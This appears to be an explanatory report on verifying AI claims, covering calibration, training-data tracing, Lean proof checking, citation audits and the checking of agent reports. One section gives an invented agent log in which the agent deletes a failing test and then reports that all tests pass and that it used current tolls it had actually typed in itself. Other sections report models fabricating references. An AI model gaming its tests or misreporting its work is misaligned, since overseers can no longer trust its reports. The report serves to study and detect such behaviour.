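In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) measured how assertive such wording is. They trained a model to score assertiveness, using people's ratings of 800 texts that included arguments, news comments and scientific writing. They then had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true and explain its judgments, and they separately estimated its internal certainty. The assertiveness scores matched people's impressions well but had little relation to GPT-4's estimated certainty. When GPT-4 was unsure, its explanations were still much too assertive.

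One possible reason is that a model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each as a direction in the space of the model's activations and finds them nearly unrelated, with a similarity below 0.04 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Xi and colleagues cite a study in which stated confidence predicted whether a model would answer or abstain far better than whether it would be right. If stated confidence mostly reflects willingness to commit to an answer, rescaling it can't make it track the chance of being right.

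Attempts to fix this therefore take the confidence score from another source. Xi and colleagues had a model answer trivia questions, replaced its stated confidence with the probe's score, and trained the base version of the model on the edited text. In one example, the model named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, when the right answer is Glasgow. It stated 85% confidence, which the edited text changed to 66%. On question sets outside the training data, this training reduced Qwen3-14B's calibration error from 0.542 to 0.113. Giving every answer to a question the same average score reduced it to 0.099. The trained model needs no probe, so the method also works in products that return only text.

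The edits changed only the numbers, and a filter removed examples whose tone clashed with the new number. So the results show that a model can learn to state better numbers, but not that it will hedge properly in an ordinary answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* avoids retraining by reading the model's internal estimate and adjusting its activations as it writes. This also reduced calibration error, but it requires access to the model's internals. A third approach changes the training reward so that the model loses points for the squared error of its stated confidence as well as for wrong answers.

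### Matching the text of the training data

Tracing a claim means looking for its origin, not estimating how likely it is to be true. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the full training data of the institute's open OLMo models, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data and keeps those made up of the least common words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how many words they share with the question and answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the tool uses an index sorted like a dictionary.

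When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same words in the training data, and a user could open the original web page. Reading the page can show that the source is unreliable or that a phrase was taken out of context. But Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. A user who wants to cite one has to check it like any other page.

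Exact matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with changed variable names. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but in snippets longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke up the match and the true source no longer ranked first.

### Estimating the influence of training documents

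Influence estimates try to measure causes directly. The ideal test would remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes, but training a large model even once is expensive. Researchers approximate the result with

influence of document d on answer q ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L measures how badly the model predicts a text, so ∇L(d) shows how training on the document would shift the weights, and ∇L(q) does the same for the answer. H corrects for how sensitive the training loss is to different weights. A document scores high if learning it would also make the answer more likely.

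Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, estimated which of the 365 million passages in the training data of a model with 8 billion weights influenced its factual answers. They compared their method with BM25, a word-matching search method. For 84.5% of facts, BM25 found a passage stating the fact among its first ten results, while the influence method did so for 51.5%. They then trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage. The passages from the influence method raised the probability of the right answer more than two and a half times as much as those from BM25.

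The passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model's answer. When the model correctly answered that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the most influential passage was about a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. When it was asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the most influential passage was about a professor called Alemayehu Mariam. In such cases, the model may be guessing from typical patterns, such as which names are common in which countries. The passages that stated the fact and those that influenced the answer overlapped more in larger models, and the model in these examples is small and old by current standards.

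Influence estimates can also be wrong. Yu, Wang and colleagues tested them on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught the model each fact (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, 2026). When one document taught each fact, a method called TRAK found it about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the test question reduced its success to nearly zero.

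Part of the problem is that the usual formula multiplies each token's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the token that states it counts for a hundredth as much as it otherwise would. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document by its few most influential tokens instead of averaging over all tokens. On their test, the share of true sources found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

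Better estimates won't always identify a single cause. Many pages give 1932 as the year the bridge opened, and removing any one of them from the training data would probably leave the answer unchanged. The model may have learned the year from all of them, including some that are no longer online.

### Recommendations without a known right answer

Calibration requires someone to find out which claims were true. That is impossible for many recommendations, such as advice on whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. For such cases, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, September 2026) proposed a "reliance certificate" that records whether a recommendation survives four kinds of test.

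| Test | Example | Result if the recommendation changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the question | Ask ten more times | No warrant |
| Reword it without changing the decision | Mention the tablet first, or ask which is worse | No warrant |
| Make it narrower | Ask about engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| Make it broader or move to a related case | Ask about high-school students | Basic warrant |

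A recommendation that passes every test gets "strong warrant". Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations got strong warrant on 36 and no warrant on 25. Recommendations from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, got no warrant on 81.

The certificate can differ sharply from a model's stated confidence. Two models gave 100% confidence in their recommendations on whether a musician should sell out a 100-seat venue or sell 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat venue, but both changed their recommendation when asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only 45% confidence in its recommendation on whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, yet that recommendation passed every test.

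Vardi and Sedoc also tried the certificate on 40 questions with categories that experts had set or checked in advance. The certificate matched the expected category for 30% to 60% of questions, depending on the model. When the experts preferred one option, a model whose certificate showed any warrant always recommended that option. People tended to agree more on questions where the models' recommendations had stronger warrant, and this pattern was significant for six of the seven models.

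The tests measure stability, so a model with a consistent bias can pass them all. They are also strict, because a model fails if it reverses one answer. If a model has a 5% chance of accidentally reversing its answer on each of eight narrower questions, it will fail that test 34% of the time. Vardi and Sedoc suggest repeating questions to reduce such errors. The list of changed answers is probably more useful than the category, because it shows the user which details would alter the recommendation.

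### Whether confidence follows the evidence

A good measure of confidence should also change when new evidence arrives. In Bayesian theory, a piece of evidence E supports a claim H when P(H | E) > P(H), counts against it when P(H | E) < P(H), and is irrelevant when the two are equal. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o follow these rules. The table shows GPT-4o's average stated confidence on 200 science questions.

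| Evidence given with the question | Stated confidence | Answers that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| A correct explanation | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half of that explanation | 94.8% | 82% |
| A false explanation | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| An explanation of something else | 86.1% | 70% |
| The right answer, reached by a guess or vague memory | 90.2% | 88% |

Confidence rose with good evidence, as the theory requires. Irrelevant explanations should have left confidence unchanged, but they lowered it even more than false ones did. In the last row, the model's accuracy rose by 15 points, so it used the answer it was given, but its confidence fell slightly. False explanations had no consistent effect across both models and several ways of measuring confidence.

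The comparison isn't a clean test of the theory, because the model could change its answer. If a false explanation makes it switch from 1932 to 1934, its confidence doesn't have to fall, because it is now confidence in a different claim. A better test would keep the claim the same and ask for its probability before and after the model sees the evidence. Both models are also old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

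### Justification or forecast

Suppose a model answers "1932" from memory and states 90% confidence, and its claims at that level have been true 90% of the time on similar questions. A reliabilist can count the stated confidence as a justification because it indicates how reliable the process is. A reader who knows the model's record has a good reason to believe the answer.

The other view is that the number is only a forecast of whether the answer is right and contains no information about the bridge. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million can be 99.9999% sure that it will lose, and that confidence is perfectly calibrated, but many philosophers deny that it entitles the person to assert before the draw that the ticket will lose. If someone disputes the year, there is also nothing in the number to examine or correct.

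The reliabilist answer is right that a good record gives the reader a reason to trust the model, as long as someone has measured that record on a suitable class of questions. The second answer is also right, because the record doesn't show what the claim itself is based on. Someone planning a quiz could reasonably accept a 90% chance that 1932 is correct, but a historian who has to defend the date still needs the museum's page.

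## Checking claims by proof, calculation and records of work

Anyone can check some claims by calculation. Construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge ended in January 1932 and the bridge opened on 19 March, so it stood finished for at least 48 days. A reader needs a source for the two dates but not for the number of days, because one line of code can count them. Someone who counts by hand may get 47 by forgetting that 1932 was a leap year. Running the calculation gives the reader a reason to believe the number, whether the model calculated it, remembered it or guessed it.

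A test suite checks a program in a similar way, by running it on chosen inputs and comparing each result with the expected one. Suppose a model writes a function that counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The function passes tests for 1932, 1933 and 2000, but it is wrong about 1900, which had no 29 February. Passing tests is good evidence about the tested inputs and weaker evidence about the rest, whereas a proof can cover every input.

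### What a proof checker verifies

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write proofs that a computer can check. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement. It means that for any two statements p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" follows. The second line is the proof, which Lean checks in five steps:

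1. By assumption, h is a proof of "p and q".
2. `h.right` takes the second half of h, so it is a proof of q.
3. `h.left` takes the first half, so it is a proof of p.
4. `And.intro` joins two proofs in the order given, so the result is a proof of "q and p".
5. The statement requires a proof of "q and p". The two match, and Lean accepts the theorem.

If the proof had `h.left` before `h.right`, it would prove "p and q". That doesn't match the statement, so Lean would reject it.

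Long proofs can be checked the same way. A large program called the elaborator translates the author's shorthand into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one (Xataka, *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*). Other programs can check an exported proof independently (de Moura 2026, *Lean*).

Lean checks that a theorem's conclusion follows from a premise p, but not whether p is true. If p is "the bridge opened in 1934", the theorem holds even if the bridge opened in another year. An author can also declare a statement to be an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, or write `sorry` in place of a missing step. A careful reader therefore asks for the list of axioms and looks for gaps.

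The kernel can also have bugs. Lean (2026) describes one, fixed in July, that let a malicious program get any statement accepted as a theorem, even a false one. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both. Running several checkers is still a good defence, because an invalid proof must exploit a flaw in each one to pass them all.

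### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also repaired proofs and corrected claims in 14 other manuscripts.

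Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, discusses the release in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. Lean would very probably have caught the error, because a step with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the step before it.

Lean code listed with a paper doesn't always prove the paper's main result. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't even state the main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who sees it listed beside the title could easily assume that it proves the conjecture.

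Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any proof that someone has "checked in Lean":

- Does the formal statement match the statement in words?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

In *On mass-produced math*, four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Buzzard wrote that many of the papers still hadn't been checked against all four questions, although he had no reason to expect failures.

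Even compiling the code can be hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile it only after the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Although anyone may check such a proof, most readers will have to rely on someone else who has checked it.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

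By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number that is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but is false. It allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Lean would reject any proof of the false version but accept a disproof, which would need only that one example. If the author had named the statement "FermatsLastTheorem", the file would contain a valid proof that "FermatsLastTheorem" is false, even though the real theorem is true. Lean doesn't check that a name matches the statement it labels, so only someone who reads the definition will see the mistake.

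How hard a statement is to read depends on its definitions, not on the length of its proof. For example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in November 2026 with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* puts the proof at roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Yet Xataka notes that the statement fits on one line and was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so it was not written to suit the proof. The Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean certified both the statement and the proof a day after the announcement, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

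The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is much harder to state. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof, and Xena estimates that the statement it proves depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is evidence against many kinds of error, since a garbled definition would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but it doesn't rule out an error that makes the theorem easier to prove.

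One way to prevent such errors is to settle the statement before anyone tries to prove it. In a discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Jason Rute described a proposal to publish every open problem in two collections as a separate file. If someone then announced a solution, others could see at once whether it had changed the theorem or added axioms. The file must still state the problem correctly. In a later discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026), Tomas Skrivan argued that a published Lean version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, was wrong.

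### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Rotating ordinary space around an axis leaves every point on the axis in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. A Hilbert space extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions, and a bounded operator can't stretch anything by more than a fixed factor. The problem concerns closed subspaces of separable complex Hilbert spaces and excludes the zero point and the whole space, which are always invariant. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace.

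Earlier attempts show why a machine check is useful here. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) reports that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer in 2013 and withdrew it after a gap was found within days. In 2023 Per Enflo posted a paper that also argued for the opposite answer. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) points out that Claude's paper doesn't identify an error in Enflo's. Claude's paper doesn't need to, because a valid counterexample implies that Enflo's argument contains an error.

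The Lean version has 3,640 lines and no missing steps, and it uses only the three standard axioms. Two other checkers also accepted its main theorems. But Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. A separate document lists differences between the two versions, such as that the Lean version builds the operator as a limit in a weaker sense than the paper does, and that one estimate is larger by a factor of two. These differences concern the construction and the argument, so they don't change the answer to the problem.

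A mistake about the type of space would have mattered far more. Enflo and Charles Read had already found such operators in the 1980s on Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces. A Lean statement that mentioned only a Banach space could therefore have had a correct proof and contributed nothing new. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the proof in isolation, ran it through three checkers, expanded every definition in the statement, and found that the statement does concern a Hilbert space.

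### When the announcement differs from the proof

Even if the formal statement is right, the accompanying paper may contain a different argument from the formal proof. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge showing that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggested that its models may have found two proofs. The result is therefore secure, but the Lean check does not verify individual steps in the paper.

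An announcement can also describe more than the proof establishes. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. The company presented this as part of one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, argues that this is misleading. The official description of the problem excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory, and the post argues that OpenAI's proof is of this weak kind. If that is correct, the announcement could be wrong even if the Lean code has no errors.

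### Proofs about software

Proofs can also replace some software tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

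РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications. Claude then wrote proofs that 239 entry points (the places where a program calls a library) would not cause crashes under stated conditions, and the proof checker Rocq verified the proofs. Where Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and wrote a new proof. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why ordinary tests had missed it.

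The guarantees cover only inputs up to a set size and programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a simplified model of Linux. Most phones and laptops use other processors, so the proofs don't directly cover the versions that run on them. Proving that a decoder never crashes also doesn't show that it decodes correctly, since a decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would never crash either.

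Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, makes the general point that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything its users will do. A proof also assumes that some surrounding software works correctly. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes an overnight test of a compression library that had a formal proof. Claude ran the library on more than 105 million inputs and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs. The proof had not covered the runtime.

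### An agent's report of its own work

An AI agent also makes claims about what it has done, such as "I ran the tests". These claims can be checked against a log of the commands the agent ran, the files it opened or changed, and the results. The software around the model should write the log, and the agent should not be able to edit it. The model's written reasoning is a poor substitute because it can omit things the model did.

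Suppose someone asks an agent to write a program that calculates the bridge's toll. This invented log records its work:

| Time | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| 10:02 | Open the file of current tolls: file not found |
| 10:05 | Create a new toll file and type in amounts |
| 10:11 | Run 12 tests: 11 pass, 1 fails |
| 10:14 | Delete the failing test |
| 10:15 | Run 11 tests: all pass |
| 10:21 | Change the program |

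The agent then reports: "The program uses the current tolls. I ran the tests, and they all pass."

A checker splits the report into claims and asks what the log should contain if each is true. "I ran the tests" requires a test command, and the log contains two. "They all pass" requires a run without failures on the finished program, with the original tests. The agent last ran the tests before the final change and after deleting a test, so the log doesn't support this claim. "Uses the current tolls" requires a file of current tolls, but the agent never found one and typed in its own amounts.

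The checker also has to go through the log to find what the agent left out of the report. If the agent had reported only "I ran the tests", the report would have been true, but the user wouldn't have learned that the toll file was missing.

Ordinary software can do part of the comparison, such as checking that the number of tests in the report matches the log and that no file changed after the last run. Judging whether an omission matters usually takes a person or a judge model, and a judge model's verdicts need to be checked against people's, as they do for citations. Restoring the original tests and rerunning them on the finished program is often a simpler way to check a claim about tests.

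A log shows what an agent did, but it may not show whether the agent did it well. If an agent reports that it read a contract and found no penalty clause, the log can confirm that the agent opened the contract, but someone has to read the contract to find out whether it has a penalty clause.

### Claims that no program can settle

These methods can't check most claims about history. No calculation can establish the date the bridge opened. Someone could enter "the bridge opened on 19 March 1932" into Lean as an axiom and derive the 48 days from it, but that would make the date no more certain. The evidence for the date is in newspapers, official records and the work of people who have compared them.

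For a medical trial, code can confirm that 30 out of 40 patients is 75%, and it can repeat the whole analysis if the data are public. It can't show that the patients described their pain accurately. Nor can it show that the drug will help other people, which would take further trials that can last for years.

A program can count the days to a legal deadline or confirm that a quoted section appears in an act, but it can't settle whether a company gave its customer "reasonable notice", because that depends on the facts of the case and on how courts have interpreted the phrase. Nor can a calculation check a model's claim that a minister resigned this morning. For that, the reader needs the resignation letter, an official announcement or a reporter who has confirmed it.

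## Auditing the citations of a deployed system

Claims about history, medicine and the news depend on sources, so anyone who runs a system that makes such claims needs to know how often its citations support them. An audit estimates this from a sample. The auditor collects realistic questions, puts them to the system, and selects claims from the answers. For each citation, the auditor checks whether the source exists, is on topic, and supports the claim.

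### Drawing the sample

The audit questions should resemble those that users ask, so the best source is usually the product's own log, with personal details removed. It also helps to sort the questions into groups, such as health, law and travel, and to draw enough from each group to estimate its error rate separately. Otherwise a good average can hide one group with many errors.

The auditor should use the same product as the users, because the same model may have a different search tool or different instructions outside that product. Products also change without warning. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that, on or around 2 February 2026, during an audit of election questions, Google's AI stopped writing summaries and returned only lists of links. An average over the whole period would have mixed results from two different products. It is therefore worth saving every answer with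 its date and a copy of each cited page.

The auditor should check a random sample of claims from the system's answers, including uncited claims. If the auditor checks only cited claims, a system can raise its score by citing less.

### How much a sample can show

Suppose an auditor checks 200 claims and finds that 30 are unsupported. The estimate is 15%, but another 200 claims would probably give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that fit the result:

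(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of unsupported claims in the sample, n is the number of claims sampled, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.15 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 11% to 21%. If the auditor had found no unsupported claims, the interval would still have reached almost 2%.

Small improvements are hard to detect with samples of this size. If the developer changes the system and a new sample of 200 has 20 unsupported claims, the measured rate has fallen from 15% to 10%. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 1 point, so the change may have had no effect. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many claims.

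The formula also assumes that the claims are independent, but claims from the same report often aren't, because an agent that misreads one page may get several claims wrong. A common correction divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of claims from each report and ρ measures how strongly errors in the same report go together. If the 200 claims come from 20 reports and ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 2.8. The sample is then worth only about 71 independent claims, and the interval widens to between 9% and 25%. Taking two claims from each of 100 reports would narrow it to between 10% and 21%, so it is better to take a few claims from many reports.

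Neither formula accounts for checking errors. Suppose a judge model flags 90% of unsupported claims but also 10% of supported ones. If it flags 15% of all claims, the true share of unsupported claims is (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or about 6%. An auditor who uses a judge therefore needs people to label part of the sample to estimate these error rates.

### Checking in order

Checking citations in a fixed order, starting with whether the cited page exists, saves work because auditors can skip the later checks if it doesn't. It also helps the developer distinguish invented addresses from misread pages, which need different fixes.

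*Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, 2026) reports a study that shows how citations drop out at each step. Just Facts, a research institute that publishes on US public policy, put 100 multiple-choice questions to ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 and asked for the address of each source. The chatbots gave 419 sources.

| Check | Sources that failed | Sources left |
| --- | --- | --- |
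| Does the page exist? | 104 | 315 (75%) |
| Is it on the topic? | 18 | 297 (71%) |
| Does it answer the question? | 77 | 220 (53%) |
| Does it avoid contradicting the chatbot's answer? | 15 | 205 (49%) |
| Is it true? | 13 | 192 (46%) |

The share of sources that passed every check was 57% for ChatGPT, 49% for Gemini, 44% for Claude and 32% for Grok. The last check concerns truth rather than support, so the overall share of sources that supported the answer was probably closer to 49% than to the 46% that passed every check. The chatbots answered 326 of the 400 questions correctly (82%), which means many correct answers came with bad sources.

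These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use. Just Facts wrote the questions to elicit political falsehoods, decided which answers were right and judged the sources itself. It also uploaded the questions together in one file, whereas most users ask one question at a time. A chatbot that has to produce 100 web addresses at once may write many of them from memory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now have newer models (GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4), whose rates could be quite different.

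### Whether the source exists

Software can check the web addresses in citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) describes a two-step method. A program requests each page and, if the request fails, looks for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed. If there is no copy, the page probably never existed.

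They applied this to ten models' answers to the same set of research questions. These are the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Addresses checked | Did not open | Probably never existed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
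| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 seem to have invented every address that failed. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models did not take the addresses they wrote from search results. For OpenAI's deep research agent, about two thirds of the failed addresses had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues read this as a sign that the agent really searched, but used an out-of-date index. However, other researchers had collected the answers earlier, so some pages may have gone offline after the agent cited them.

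The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Gemini's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses, so the combined rate mostly reflects that one agent. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than most of the ordinary search models, so the comparison doesn't show that deep research leads to more invention.

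The method can misclassify individual addresses. If a real page was never archived and has since gone offline, the program counts it as invented. But the researchers excluded pages that block automated visitors, since nearly all of these opened in a normal browser. A careless link checker would report many of them as dead, especially the pages of academic publishers.

In a larger test with 168,021 web addresses, 9.4% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not open, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate also varied by subject, and Claude's ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. Gemini's rate in healthcare and medicine was also higher than its overall rate, at 5.3%, while GPT-5.1's was lower, at 7.1%.

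Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues let three models check links with a tool called urlhealth while answering and replace bad addresses. The share of addresses that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true figure for GPT-5.1 may be a little higher than 0.6%, because the paper's breakdown lists 1.8% of that model's final addresses as probably invented. The checker couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, though most of a sample of these were live.

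A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did much worse with the same tool. It kept proposing addresses that the checker had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final addresses still failed. A model can also replace a dead link with a live page that doesn't support the claim, so a developer who adds a link checker should again measure how often the cited pages support the claims.

### Fabricated references in published papers

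References to books and articles need a different check, because many have no web address. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for scholarly references without giving them a search tool, then looked for the references in three databases. The share that could not be found ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The older Claude Haiku 3.5 had a lower rate of 48.8%. All ten models invented more references when asked for recent work than for foundational work, perhaps because recent papers appear less often in training data.

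These rates are probably slightly too high. When a model with web search rechecked 75 of the references that the databases had missed, it found that 8 were real. Naser also found that when at least three models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore a useful first filter, although it doesn't show that the paper supports the claim.

Some fabricated references get published. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit in *The Lancet* of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The audit doesn't prove that language models wrote these references, since some may come from deliberate fraud or from paper mills, which are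 businesses that sell fake research. But the tenfold increase came as researchers took up language models, so the models very likely contributed.

Conferences on language technology show a similar rise. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked every paper from three of these conferences and found non-existent references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.3%) and 275 from 2025 (2.6%). A person confirmed each case. The program that flagged suspicious references considered only those that mentioned certain publishers and archives, so the real numbers are probably higher. Most of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious references among dozens of good ones, which helps explain why reviewers missed them.

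A fabricated reference can include a working link, so a citation check has to compare the reference's title and authors with those of the linked paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 fabricated references from 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted in 2025. At least 29 of the references had an identifier, such as a link or document number, that led to a real paper with a different title or different authors. A reviewer who follows such a link and sees a real paper may look no further. One invented reference had already appeared in an early version of another paper, so a model may have learned it from there, or an author may have copied it.

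Automatic reference checkers help, but they flag many real references. Badalova and Mayr tested five checkers on 104 references, 33 of which had problems.

| Checker | Problems caught, out of 33 | Good references flagged, out of 71 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Many false alarms came from software that misread the PDF or from databases that lacked the work. In most papers, far fewer than a third of the references have problems, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags. If 10 out of 1,000 references were fabricated, RefChecker would catch nearly all 10 at the rates in the table, but it would also flag about 500 real ones. A person has to look up each flagged reference before anyone accuses an author of inventing it.

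### Whether the source supports the claim

Most citations from current research agents lead to a real page on the right subject. A more common failure is that the page doesn't support the claim. In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues published results for 14 models that had searched the web and written cited reports. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
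| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that the study counts as frontier, the share of cited pages that supported the claim ranged from 39% to 77%. Newer models weren't always better. Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.2. All of GPT-5.4's sampled links worked and nearly all led to relevant pages, so someone who clicked a few would get a good impression, but fewer than half of the pages supported the claim.

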